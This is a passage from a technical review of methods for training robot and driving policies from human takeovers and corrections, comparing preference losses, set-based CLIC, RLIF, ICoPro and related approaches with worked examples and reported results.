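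Evidence from language models also supports dropping similar pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, likelihood displacement cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses the model represented most similarly prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a cloning term. For robots, this suggests measuring similarity inside the network as well as by steering angle. But no such filter will remove "right over left" if the network represents the two actions very differently.

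A tie model can handle both cases, provided that someone identifies the ties. Chen and colleagues adapt two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. In the one by Rao and Kupper, if d is the scaled difference in log-probability that the loss uses, the chances of a win and a tie are

P(win) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α)

Here α is the threshold below which people have trouble noticing a difference. Chen and colleagues set it to log 3, so that two equally good options tie half the time. Training on a tie moves d towards zero instead of widening the gap between the options.

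They tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest quality scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if they had clear winners made the results worse, but adding them to the tie models did not.

A takeover log has no tie labels, and using a tie model without them would make the problem worse. At d = 0, a recorded win produces an update 1.5 times as large as under Bradley-Terry, because a clear win implies a larger difference in a model that allows ties. Tie labels could come from near-identical actions, or from states where the agent had previously done the same thing without a takeover. None of the takeover studies discussed so far has tried adding tie labels in this way.

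Another approach is to limit how far a preference can push the policy, as IPO does with its fixed target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the IPO loss, in effect, as (βz − ½)², with z measured relative to the reference policy. Label smoothing keeps the ordinary loss but treats each label as wrong with a small probability, here 10%. For β = 0.1 and a reference with even odds, the best odds of right over left are:

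| Training loss | Right wins 3 of 4 pairs | Right wins every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference loss | 59,049 to 1 | No finite limit |
| With 10% label smoothing | 4,784 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| IPO | 12 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| Preference loss plus cloning | 3.4 to 1 | No finite limit |

Smoothing makes the optimum finite, but it is far too weak at this β. To bring a one-sided preference down to 3 to 1, the system would have to treat 47% of the labels as wrong, which would leave almost nothing to learn from. None of the takeover studies above reports testing smoothing.

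IPO looks much better in the table, but when Cai and colleagues tried IPO and SLiC on takeovers, neither did better than cloning alone. Both train toward the same gap in log-probability however far apart the actions are, so these results don't rule out a limit that grows with that distance.

With all these repairs, the system still has to infer why the person took over. It could instead let the person report the reason, perhaps with one button for "that was dangerous" and another for "I would have done it differently". Pressing a button once per takeover would take far less effort than labelling every step. The system could then rank the human's action above the agent's only after a dangerous moment and treat the rest of the human driving as demonstration. Huang and colleagues' wheelchair study shows why the cause matters, since many of its early takeovers corrected the chair's failure to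 follow its plan, not the plan itself. However, the answer would explain only why the takeover began, so a safe left pass proposed five metres later would still have to be judged separately or left unlabelled.

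## Replacing the pair with a set of acceptable actions

*From Action Labels to Sets*, by Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, proposes CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), which treats a correction as evidence that good actions lie somewhere in a region around the human's action, rather than as a judgment about exactly two actions. CLIC trains the policy to choose from that region, so the human's action can be somewhat off as long as the region contains a good one.

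### Half-space, cone and ball

The widest version of the region is a half-space, which contains every action closer to the human's than to the agent's:

|a − a_h| ≤ |a − a_n|

A narrower version is a cone, which keeps only the actions that lie roughly in the direction of the correction. The narrowest is a ball around the human's action:

|a − a_h| ≤ (1 − ε) |a_h − a_n|

ε is a number between 0 and 1, and a larger ε gives a smaller ball. Suppose an action consists of steering and acceleration. If the agent proposed (0, 0) and the person steered right without touching the pedals, giving (0.4, 0), the two actions are 0.4 apart. With ε = 0.5, the ball has a radius of 0.2.

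| Steering, acceleration | In the half-space? | In the ball? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0 (the human's action) | yes | yes |
| 0.5, 0.1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 (full lock) | yes | no |
| 0.3, −1 (some steering, hard braking) | yes | no |
| 0, −1 (hard braking, straight ahead) | no | no |
| 0, 0 (the agent's action) | no | no |

The half-space is too broad to use alone because it includes steering at full lock. It also excludes braking in a straight line, which the supervisor might have accepted. These regions are defined by geometric closeness to the human's action, which is only a rough guide to what a person would accept.

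The agent's action affects the ball only through its distance from the human's. If the agent had proposed steering 0.8 instead of 0, the ball would be the same. When the two actions nearly coincide, the ball shrinks almost to a point and CLIC does much the same as cloning. This avoids the problem that near-identical steering angles cause for fixed labels of +1 and −1.

### Training on a region

CLIC builds a target distribution by taking the current policy and reweighting it towards the region:

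π_target(a | s) ∝ p(a is in the set) · π(a | s)

Training then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from this target to the policy. For a set with a hard edge, p is 1 inside and 0 outside. Take steering alone, with the same correction from 0 to 0.4, so that the set runs from 0.2 to 0.6:

| Steering | Policy now | CLIC's target | Cloning's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 (agent) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
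| 0.2 | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 (human) | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 17% | 0% |

Inside the set, the target keeps the policy's own proportions. The policy already preferred 0.2 to 0.4, and nothing in the correction contradicts that.

With a hard edge, the target is the policy divided by π(set), the total probability it gives to the set. The divergence is therefore just

−log π(set)

which is −log 0.30, or 1.20, in the example. It reaches zero once the policy always chooses from the set, and then the push stops. A pairwise preference loss has no such stopping point.

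Cloning and ranking are both special cases of this loss. If the set shrinks to the human's action alone, the loss becomes −log π(a_h), which is behavioural cloning. To get ranking, keep the set but pretend that the human's action and the agent's are the only two actions that exist. The policy's probability of choosing from the set is then

π(a_h) / [π(a_h) + π(a_n)] = σ(log π(a_h) − log π(a_n))

and its negative logarithm is the preference loss with β = 1. So CLIC differs from cloning in how many actions count as right, and from ranking in how many actions it compares.

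For a policy with a separate score for each option, a gradient step on −log π(set) lowers the score of every action outside the set in proportion to its current probability. Cloning lowers those scores by the same amount, so both methods suppress the agent's mistake equally. Unlike the set method, cloning also lowers the scores of the human's action's neighbours.

In practice the edge of the set is soft. *CLIC-Chunks*, a student project by Saravanan, Li and Kober that extends the method, defines membership as a sigmoid of the radius minus the distance from a_h, so membership is one half at the edge and rises towards a_h. If a system repeats the update many times on one pair, this slope still slowly draws the policy towards the human's action.

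### Combining several corrections

One region is vague, but regions from different corrections in the same state can overlap. The actions that survive are those in the intersection. With ε = 0.5, three invented corrections narrow it like this:

| Agent proposed | Person steered | Ball | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.225 to 0.475 | 0.225 to 0.475 |
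| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 to 0.475 | 0.325 to 0.475 |

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues prove that the combined set converges on the best action, or on the best actions where there are several. Half-spaces help explain why. Each correction removes every action within a certain distance of the agent's proposal, equal to half the gap between that proposal and the human's action. If the policy then proposes only actions that remain, its proposals must stay at least that far apart. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, with corrections of at least 0.1, the proposals are at least 0.05 apart, so there can be at most 41 of them. Any later corrections must be smaller than 0.1.

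The best action, a*, has to survive all of this. For half-spaces, it must be closer to the human's action than to the agent's every time. For balls the requirement is stricter:

|a_h − a*| ≤ (1 − ε) |a_h − a_n|

The person's error can be no larger than a fixed share of the gap between the agent's action and the person's. When the agent proposes 0 and the person steers 0.4, an error of 0.2 does no harm. When the agent proposes 0.38, the allowance is only 0.01, and people can't steer that precisely. CLIC therefore tolerates the largest errors early in training, when the agent is badly wrong. Late corrections can easily exclude the best action, although by then the ball is so small that cloning would go wrong in much the same way.

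A real system seldom sees the same state twice, so the network has to combine sets across similar states. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* that their version of the method trains on all the corrections without computing an intersection. If the sets overlap, the summed loss is lowest when the policy stays within the overlap.

If the sets from different corrections don't overlap, the policy splits its probability between them. Suppose three corrections give sets to the right of an obstacle and one gives a set to the left. If the three right-hand sets share an overlap, and the policy puts probability p there and the rest on the left-hand set, the loss is −3 log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.75. The policy then matches the 3-to-1 ratio in the corrections, whereas a pairwise loss with a small β would exaggerate it. This requires a policy that can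 represent two separate routes.

### What one ranking leaves free

CLIC's main objection to pairwise training is that a pair constrains only two points in a continuous action space. How much this matters depends on the policy. A Gaussian policy with a fixed variance can adjust only its mean, so any change at those two points shifts the whole distribution. The mean can overshoot, but the distribution can't develop a second peak away from the two points.

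An energy-based policy can satisfy the preference label and still choose a bad action. Its network gives every action a number, called the energy, and the policy tends to choose actions with low energy. Suppose training gives the human's action an energy of −1 and the agent's +1, as the label requires, but turning the wheel fully left has an energy of −2. The car then turns hard left, even though the human's action ranks above the agent's.

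CLIC finds such places by sampling. In the version that Saravanan, Li and Kober describe, the system starts with random actions and moves them toward lower energy, with some noise, so they collect at the policy's current low points. It adds the human's and the agent's actions to this sample and trains on all of them. If the policy had a low point at full left lock, actions there would appear in the sample, fall outside the acceptable set and lose probability.

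In simulations with accurate corrections, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues report average success rates of 0.954 and 0.974 for two variants of CLIC, 0.960 for a diffusion policy trained by cloning, and 0.066 for proxy value propagation (PVP). The first three rates are nearly equal, so when corrections are accurate, using sets of acceptable actions has no clear advantage over cloning with an expressive policy.

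The 0.066 result seems to be strong evidence against labels of +1 and −1, but it is evidence against PVP as a whole only if the adapted version kept the TD loss. Without that loss, the comparison tests only the two labels, which had already proved too weak on their own in driving.

Sampling also has a limit. Saravanan, Li and Kober trained CLIC to predict short sequences of actions, called chunks, instead of single actions. Performance broke down once a chunk contained more than about 20 numbers. On a hammering task with four controls, success was 99% for chunks of four steps, 81% for five and zero for eight. On a can-lifting task with seven controls, it was 94% for two steps, 58% for three and zero for five. Running the sampler for longer made almost no difference. If the sampler can't find the policy's bad low points, the set loss can't remove them, and CLIC still has a milder form of the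 problem it was designed to solve.

### Sets for a diffusion policy

Li, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the idea to diffusion policies, which handle chunks well. For each step of a chunk, they draw a ball around the human's action, with a radius proportional to the distance between that action and the one the robot would have taken. The policy then generates a chunk by removing noise in stages, and after every stage the system replaces any action outside its ball with the human's. The finished chunk becomes the target for an ordinary cloning loss.

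The researchers compared more than five training methods on four simulated manipulation tasks. A simulated teacher stepped in during practice, and in the noisy condition they added Gaussian noise to the teacher's actions.

| Policy and training | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, sets | 0.918 | 0.865 |
| Diffusion, cloning | 0.878 | 0.711 |
| Diffusion, cloning plus DPO | 0.691 | 0.621 |
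| Energy-based, CLIC | 0.772 | 0.606 |
| Energy-based, cloning with counterexamples | 0.559 | 0.293 |

The third row is the best available test of the objection to pairs, because it adds a ranking loss to the same policy that the second row trains by cloning alone. On pushing a T-shaped block with accurate corrections, the policy scored 0.633 with or without the ranking loss. Adding the loss lowered the score by seven points on picking up a can, 26 on fitting a square nut and 42 on a two-arm lift. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that ranking leaves most of the space of chunks unconstrained, and that this hurts performance more on harder tasks with more dimensions.

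The pattern fits their explanation, but they offer it only as a possibility, and there are others. They note that DPO needs a strong pretrained policy. The problem may also be that a diffusion policy's preference loss pushes without a limit, rather than that comparisons are missing. Ranking can work with diffusion policies. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it beat cloning when operators had previewed the motion they were rejecting. A simulated teacher that overrides a chunk of robot actions doesn't provide the same assurance about each action.

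Sets of acceptable actions helped both kinds of policy, especially when the corrections were noisy. A diffusion policy trained by cloning learns to reproduce the noise, whereas a target drawn from a ball can stay near what the policy already does. CLIC's lead over the energy-based method it was compared with also grew with noise, though CLIC and the cloned diffusion policy each dropped about 17 points. CLIC had nearly tied with diffusion in the earlier simulations, but it did not in these tasks, where the policies worked from camera images and CLIC chose one action at a time.

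Each policy in the table gathered its own corrections, so part of the gain could come from better data. To check, the researchers trained both methods on fixed datasets for the square nut. Training with sets beat cloning on every dataset, including the one the cloned policy had gathered. Both methods also did better with data from the set-trained policy, apparently because that policy had covered a wider area around the teacher's path.

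### Does the displaced action still matter?

The result on one of those fixed datasets is harder to reconcile with the theory, because sets still beat cloning even though the data were ordinary demonstrations, with no takeovers and so no displaced actions. For each human action, Li, Chen and colleagues invented a negative one at a fixed distance in an arbitrary direction, which amounts to drawing a ball of constant size.

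Some of the benefit must therefore come from softening the target, which uses no information about what the agent got wrong. The displaced action could add to that benefit by making the ball larger the further off the agent was. Training on the same takeovers with a constant radius would show how much this scaling helps.

The real-robot tests suggest that the corrections helped, but they don't establish why. In one task, a robot arm had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. The researchers trained on 50 demonstrations, then added 40 episodes with human corrections, and tested each policy from 40 starting positions per difficulty level.

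| Training data and method | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, cloning | 18/40 | 0/40 |
| Demonstrations, sets | 23/40 | 0/40 |
| With corrections, cloning | 35/40 | 23/40 |
| With corrections, sets | 39/40 | 35/40 |

A difference of 12 successes in 40 on the hard level is unlikely to be luck. But the person had been correcting the set-trained policy, so the data addressed that policy's mistakes rather than those of the policy it was compared with. On a longer task, assembling a small round table, training on sets also had its largest advantage when the data included corrections, with 20 trials per result. Li, Chen and colleagues credit the negative actions in both cases. A larger benefit from softening could produce the same pattern, since human corrections are probably less tidy than demonstrations.

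### A nudge instead of a takeover

Regions are especially useful when the person doesn't supply a complete action. A relative correction gives a change to what the agent is doing, such as "further right". A partial correction covers only some of the controls.

Suppose the agent holds straight, the best steering is 0.4 and the person taps a button for "right". If the system treats the tap as a step of 0.1, cloning would train the agent towards 0.1, far too little. A ball with ε = 0.5 would run from 0.05 to 0.15 and exclude 0.4. The half-space accepts everything above 0.05, including 0.4. If the agent later proposes 0.7 and the person taps "left", that rules out everything above 0.65, and further taps narrow the range around 0.4. The taps only need to be in the correct direction and small enough that they don't land further from the best action than the agent was.

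The half-space suits partial corrections for a similar reason. In the earlier example, the driver changed the steering and left the pedals alone. Cloning would copy the agent's acceleration as though the driver had chosen it, and the ball would keep the policy close to that acceleration. The half-space accepts any acceleration, because the correction contained no information about it.

The diffusion version's ball assumes that the person took over completely, and Li, Chen and colleagues say that this version can't use relative corrections.

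A nudge can also serve as an exact target instead of defining a region. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets a person shift a robot's motion while the policy keeps running, by moving a virtual-reality controller with a button held down. The system smooths the shift, adds it to the policy's action and lets it fade after the person releases the button. It then uses the resulting action as an exact target for a small add-on of about 10,000 parameters, leaving the original policy frozen. Some successful episodes without corrections help preserve the rest of the robot's behaviour.

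Across four tabletop tasks, including pouring and insertion, the corrected policy succeeded in 80% of cases that had previously failed. Welte and colleagues address near misses, which a small shift can fix. The nudge also updates about 15 times a second, so the person can watch the robot move and stop when the position looks right. An exact target is reasonable here because the correction gives a size as well as a direction, whereas a single button tap gives only a direction.

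### The safe left pass is still outside

All of these sets exclude the agent's action. The half-space excludes it by definition, and the ball excludes it for any ε above zero. CLIC widens the set of good actions around the human's choice, but it still assumes that the human was right to reject the agent's. If the agent proposed a safe pass on the left and the human went right, the left pass is wrong under CLIC too.

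A wide ball can even make matters worse. Suppose the agent steered −0.5 to pass an obstacle on the left and the person steered 0.4 to pass it on the right. The gap is 0.9, so with ε = 0.5 the ball runs from −0.05 to 0.85, which includes straight ahead. If the policy had given left 70%, straight ahead 15% and various right turns the other 15%, the new target would be straight ahead half the time. The ball is widest when the human and the agent disagree most, and large disagreements often arise because there is a good route on each side of an obstacle.

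A smaller ball avoids this. With a radius of 10% of the gap, it would run from 0.31 to 0.49. Saravanan, Li and Kober found that a 10% radius gave an average success rate of 49% at picking up a can, compared with 36% for a 30% radius. The choice made little difference on three other tasks. But a smaller ball also makes the method closer to plain cloning and less tolerant of the person's errors.

The steps where the agent passed on the left and nobody stepped in are the evidence that left was acceptable. The diffusion version leaves those steps out of its training pairs, as HG-DAgger does. A system could instead draw a small ball of acceptable actions around each unchallenged action, except for the last few before a takeover, which Sirius also leaves out. Three corrections to the right and five unchallenged passes on the left would then give a policy that goes left about 62% of the time.

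## When the human's action was not the better one

Widening the target around the human's action allows for small errors, but it still depends on the assumption that the human's action was better than the agent's, and sometimes it is worse.

A human can drive badly and still choose a better action than the agent's. Suppose the supervisor notices an obstacle late and brakes so hard that the car skids to a halt a metre short of it. The agent shouldn't copy that braking, but its own action, holding straight, would have ended in a crash, so the label "human better" is true. Late and clumsy corrections therefore harm imitation more easily than ranking.

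The preference label is false when the agent's proposed action was better than the human's. A startled driver may brake hard with a truck close behind, just as the agent was about to swerve safely. A gamepad may turn the wheels all the way when the driver meant to make a small adjustment. An operator may fumble an insertion that the robot was about to complete, or may pull the robot off a good route because it looks unfamiliar.

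### Progress lost during takeovers

The eight people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study already knew how to operate robots remotely, so their errors weren't beginners' errors. They used a 3D mouse to move a simulated arm's gripper in three directions and to open or close it. The tasks gave a reward only at the end, so the value of a state is roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps an ideal policy would still need. Taking logarithms turns values back into steps. By this measure, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% ended further from success than they began.

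Teegavarapu and colleagues also divided the steps remaining after each action by the steps remaining after the best action. The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. The average for corrections looks too high to take literally. A robot that is 50 steps from its goal and moves the wrong way once should need about 52 steps, a ratio of 1.04. States very close to the goal, or errors in the learned values, probably dominate the average.

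None of these figures shows that the agent would have done better, because the robot might have done even worse if left alone. The same study's direct comparison of the two actions' values is still the best evidence on whether the label is correct.

People may be least reliable when a task requires the most precision. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, measured how much human actions varied across 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot. The actions were similar when people picked up the knot but inconsistent in states that required precision. Mandlekar and colleagues gave takeovers extra weight partly because the human's actions show how to get through these difficult states. Any single human action in such a state may be a poor guide, even if the average is good.

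Peng and colleagues warn that suboptimal human behaviour will damage proxy value propagation (PVP), and they refer to an appendix for support. The appendix contains no experiment with poor supervisors, however, only the safety bound mentioned earlier. In full, it limits the discounted number of unwanted actions during training to

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here κ is the share of steps on which the agent takes an unwanted action and the human doesn't stop it, ε is the human's own error rate, and ψ is the share of steps under human control. If κ is 1%, ε is 5% and the human drives 37% of the time, as in the keyboard experiment, at most 2.85% of executed steps are unwanted. The proof requires the human's error rate to stay below ε in the states where takeovers happen, but the stated assumption limits only the average error when the human drives alone, and people could easily make more mistakes in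 an emergency.

### Competent robots attract needless corrections

Wang and colleagues measured two kinds of mistaken supervision in a study of robot competence, in which a robot arm put shapes into matching holes. The last row of the table combines the two rates above it with the share of attempts on course to succeed, which was 75% for the competent robot and 25% for the incompetent one.

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
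|---|---|---|
| Failing attempts that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Sound attempts that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Share of all corrections that were needless | about 23% | under 1% |

A much larger share of people's corrections were needless with the competent robot than with the poor one, partly because people were stricter with it and partly because it made fewer real mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The rate of needless corrections varied widely between participants, so a few strict supervisors may account for much of the average.

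Most needless corrections probably didn't make the outcome worse. Wang and colleagues note that these corrections still reflect the right goal, since people were guiding the shape towards the correct hole. But a pairwise label would count the robot's sound plan as the worse option.

The researchers also varied whether the arm took an efficient path, exaggerated its motion to make the target obvious, or first headed towards holes it wasn't going to use. The style of motion had no significant effect on either kind of error, so the study doesn't confirm that people overrule sound behaviour because it looks unfamiliar. However, with only ten people for each combination of competence and motion, it could have missed a moderate effect.

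People did step in earlier when the robot was competent. When the motion was efficient or exaggerated, about 14% to 16% of the competent robot's path remained, compared with 4% to 5% for the incompetent one. So an agent that improves during training may receive late corrections at first and needless ones later. The robots in this study only appeared to learn, so nobody has yet observed that shift in a single training run.

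### RLIF: learning from when people step in

Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF), the method of Luo and colleagues, penalises only the agent's last step before a takeover, without any assumption about whose action was better. The human's steps also go into the training data, but without a bonus. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that someone else chose, then trains the agent to collect as few penalties as possible.

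In the invented log, holding straight at 30 metres receives −1. The value of holding straight at 40 metres depends on what the policy would do next. If it would still hold straight at 30 metres, the earlier step has a value of about −0.99 with a discount of 0.99. Once the policy has learned to swerve at 30 metres and avoid a takeover, that value returns to 0. RLIF can therefore distinguish a harmless step from the mistake that followed it. This is an advantage over PVP, which can pass a value of +0.99 to the step that caused the takeover, and over methods that mark a fixed number of earlier steps as bad.

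For their simulations, Luo and colleagues needed a rule for when the supervisor steps in. They separated the supervisor's driving from the supervisor's judgement. The driving comes from a policy that may be poor, and the judgement comes from a reference value function, Q_ref, that may be much better:

P(takeover in s) = β if Q_ref(s, a_h) > Q_ref(s, a_n) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

The supervisor tolerates a shortfall of δ, and β is close to 1, for example 0.95. This model fits a passenger who drives badly but recognises a dangerous turn.

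The rule compares the human's action with the agent's, as a pairwise label does. Suppose β = 0.95 and the human's action is better by more than δ in half of all states where the agent is in control. The human's action will then be better by that margin at the start of 95% of takeovers. If it is better by that margin in only 10% of states, the figure is 68%. RLIF doesn't use this information, but a ranking method could have learned from many correct labels in these simulations, even with a weak driver.

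### What the theorem covers

The main theorem limits how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best possible one. Write V*, V_ref and V_exp for the total reward that the best policy, the reference policy and the human expert can expect. The shortfall is at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

This ε measures how often the learned policy's action differs from the expert's or the reference's, whichever difference is more frequent. The corresponding bound for DAgger replaces the minimum with V* − V_exp. If the best policy has a value of 100, the reference 95 and the expert 88, and the last term is 5, the bounds are 10 for RLIF and 17 for DAgger.

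The proof relies on the policy finding behaviour that avoids justified takeovers. Because β is above one half, this behaviour leads to fewer takeovers than any other. The policy then loses at most δ per step compared with the reference, and summing the discounted losses gives the last term.

The theorem's assumptions, which include that the expert's own driving would not provoke justified takeovers, are more restrictive than the formula suggests. In proving the theorem, Luo and colleagues also show that the learned policy's value is within δε / (1 − γ) of both the expert's and the reference's. The expert's and the reference's values can therefore differ by at most twice that amount, or 10 in the example. The theorem doesn't cover an expert who earns 20 when the reference earns 95, so the case for learning from a very weak driver has to come from the experiments.

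### A 15% expert and a score of 108

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation on a robot hand turning a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. The pen scores are success rates. The walker and hopper scores are scaled so that a strong reference policy scores 100, and a policy can exceed 100.

| Task and expert's level | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Cloning the starting data |
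|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker, 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 65 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

With weak experts, HG-DAgger did worse than cloning the data it started with, so adding the corrections hurt performance. RLIF did much better than both the expert and HG-DAgger. The gap between well-timed and random takeovers confirms that the timing carried useful information.

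However, RLIF had good examples to learn from even when the person correcting it performed poorly. Its starting data came from expert-level datasets, with 50 trajectories each for the pen and the hopper and 10 for the walker, and it kept these trajectories in its training data. That may help explain how the hopper reached 75 with random takeovers from a 15% expert. A test with demonstrations as poor as the corrections would have been harder.

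The comparison also doesn't include a method that ranks the human's action against the agent's. HG-DAgger copies the human's action, so a poor action hurts it even when the agent's was worse. These results are evidence against imitating weak experts, but they don't show how a pairwise loss would have performed on the same takeovers.

RLIF scored much lower when the supervisor judged badly. On the walker, replacing the good reference values with values learned from a 10% policy reduced the score from 103 to 34 with the 20% expert. With the 110% expert, the score fell from 109 to 79, although the standard deviation of 50 makes that result very uncertain.

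Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the robot learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a 95% success rate.

### What the penalty leaves out

A penalty signals that something went wrong, but not what to do instead. When the person steers right at 25 metres and no further takeover follows, the algorithm can learn from the recorded steps that steering right is safe. But it treats the human's step as ordinary experience with a reward of 0 and has to learn that step's value by trial and error, whereas PVP and cloning use the person's choice immediately.

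RLIF doesn't penalise the safe left pass proposed at 20 metres, because the car never carried it out and no takeover began there. It does penalise passing on the left if the supervisor takes over every time the agent does it. Needless takeovers are mostly harmless if they happen equally often whatever the agent does, since they lower the value of every action by about the same amount. Takeovers that reflect a habit are more damaging. If a supervisor always objects to overtaking, the agent will learn never to overtake, as it would with a pairwise loss.

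RLIF also has no reward for finishing the task, so standing still is an optimal policy unless someone intervenes. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress stalls. TD learning can reduce the harm of a late intervention by carrying the −1 penalty back to earlier steps, though the penalty may still fall on an action that was already correcting the problem. If people become stricter as the agent improves, as the competence study suggests, they may penalize an action late in training that they would have accepted earlier.

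The lost information mattered when real people supervised the agent and training time was short. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' second experiment, four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, lifting a block (8,000 steps per method) and moving a can (12,000 steps). RLIF failed to learn in that time, while HG-DAgger, which treats all the human's actions as correct, made some progress. Noisy advice can evidently be more useful than no advice when an agent has only a few thousand steps to learn from.

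### Letting a reward overrule the person

A compromise is to treat the human's action as advice and use a task reward to correct it. RLIF and PVP were designed to avoid needing a reward, but even a rough one can be useful.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combine the two in a method called ICoPro. The human here doesn't take over a running system. Instead, a labeller reviews recorded stretches of the agent's behaviour and supplies a better action where one seems necessary. For a labelled action a_L, ICoPro minimises a margin loss:

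max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_L, a)] − Q(s, a_L)

The term l is 0 for the labelled action and a fixed margin C for every other action. The loss is zero when the labelled action's value exceeds every other action's by at least C. It therefore ranks the human's choice above all other actions, including ones that nobody proposed, whereas a takeover pair ranks it only above the agent's action. Unlike PVP, the loss sets a minimum gap between values and lets their overall level follow the reward.

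Training alternates between three phases. First, the agent acts and the labeller corrects a few of its steps. The value network then trains on the corrections alone until it reproduces a set proportion of them. Finally, it trains on the reward and the corrections together. For states without a correction, it uses the action that an older copy of the network rates highest as a substitute label, which reduces the need for human input and steadies training.

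The weight of the margin loss determines how wrong a correction must be before the reward outweighs it. In a simplified case with one state and two actions, let the reward support a value v_L for the labelled action and v_o for the other, and let the margin loss have weight m relative to the squared errors in the two values. While the margin loss is active, it raises the labelled action's value by m/2 and lowers the other's by m/2. The labelled action therefore keeps the higher value unless v_o exceeds v_L by more than m, so the agent learns the human's small errors but not the large ones.

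Jiang, Feng and colleagues tested this mainly with trained networks as labellers, who corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. These are the scores on three Atari games with the larger label budget:

| Method | Seaquest | Boxing | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | 1,072 | 66 | 26,866 |
| Reward only | 707 | 2 | 19,414 |
| Corrections only, based on HG-DAgger | 790 | 25 | 13,259 |
| PVP with the reward added | 771 | 13 | 7,729 |
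| ICoPro | 1,275 | 62 | 23,344 |

ICoPro did better than either source alone on all three games and beat its own labeller on Seaquest. The PVP result is weaker evidence against fixed targets than it looks, because PVP was designed for continuous takeovers and here received only scattered corrections. The labellers had also been trained on the Atari reward, so there was no real conflict between the two sources' goals. The same study's driving task was a better test of such conflict, since some of its rewards differed from the labeller's.

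To test the effect of human error directly, the researchers replaced some of the corrections with random actions in the driving task, Boxing and Seaquest. Performance held up while fewer than 25% were random. When 50% were random, ICoPro did considerably better than the labeller. Random mistakes are easier to average out than consistent ones, but the agent also often outperformed labellers who were weaker players overall and chose poorly where to intervene.

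With fewer than 500 labels from real people, the driving agent crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a policy that cloned the same labels. The reward in this version penalised only crashes.

### Bonuses, tolerances and directions

Robot studies from 2025 and 2026 differ in which part of a human action they trust. Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, gives human steps a bonus b but keeps two value functions. One learns only from the task reward. The other, which guides the policy, uses this target for a human step:

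r + b + γ Q_task(s', a')

Because Q_task contains no bonus, the bonus can't raise the value of the mistake that led to the takeover, which addresses the danger that the agent will learn to provoke takeovers. With a single value function, performance fell as the bonus grew, whereas Q-OIL remained stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. If the bonus b is 0.1, another action has to be more than 0.1 better on the task before its value exceeds that of the human's action. A weak cloning term also pulls the agent somewhat further towards the human's action.

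On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, compared with none for reinforcement learning with cloning. It poured coffee beans successfully in 70% of ten trials, compared with 30% for the other method. During training on the bottle task, humans took over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the other method. The tests were small, but the difference in success on the bottle task is large.

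Zhao and colleagues instead let the robot depart from the human's action where people are inconsistent. Their constraint is

|π(s) − μ(s)| ≤ κσ(s)

where μ is the average human action, σ is its estimated spread, and κ (unrelated to Peng and colleagues' κ) sets the tolerance. If people steer 0.4 on average with a spread of 0.05, and κ is 1, the policy should stay between 0.35 and 0.45. With a spread of 0.3, the range widens to 0.1 to 0.7 and the task reward has more influence. A learned penalty for each state enforces the limit. The method cut the time to reach 90% success by at least half compared with HIL-SERL.

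Consistent actions can still be wrong, however. If a driver always brakes too late, the spread is small, so the robot must brake late too. If drivers pass an obstacle on both sides, the spread is large and the average action steers straight at the obstacle. The wide tolerance then allows either safe route, but the robot has to use the reward to find one. *OHP-RL*, which lowered PVP's label values, also holds that corrections needn't be the best actions overall, and uses them as reference signals for updating the policy.

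*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, 2026) uses only the place and direction of each human correction. The method adds a small learned adjustment to a frozen policy. States before a takeover determine when the adjustment switches on, the human's movements define the directions it may explore, and the task reward determines which adjustment it learns. Two or three directions captured 96.0% to 97.7% of the squared size of the corrections to a seven-jointed arm. Average success on three precision tasks rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. A human who moved the arm too far would do little harm under this method, but one who consistently moved it in the wrong directions could prevent the method from finding the best adjustment.

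### TakeVLA: exploring the scene of a takeover

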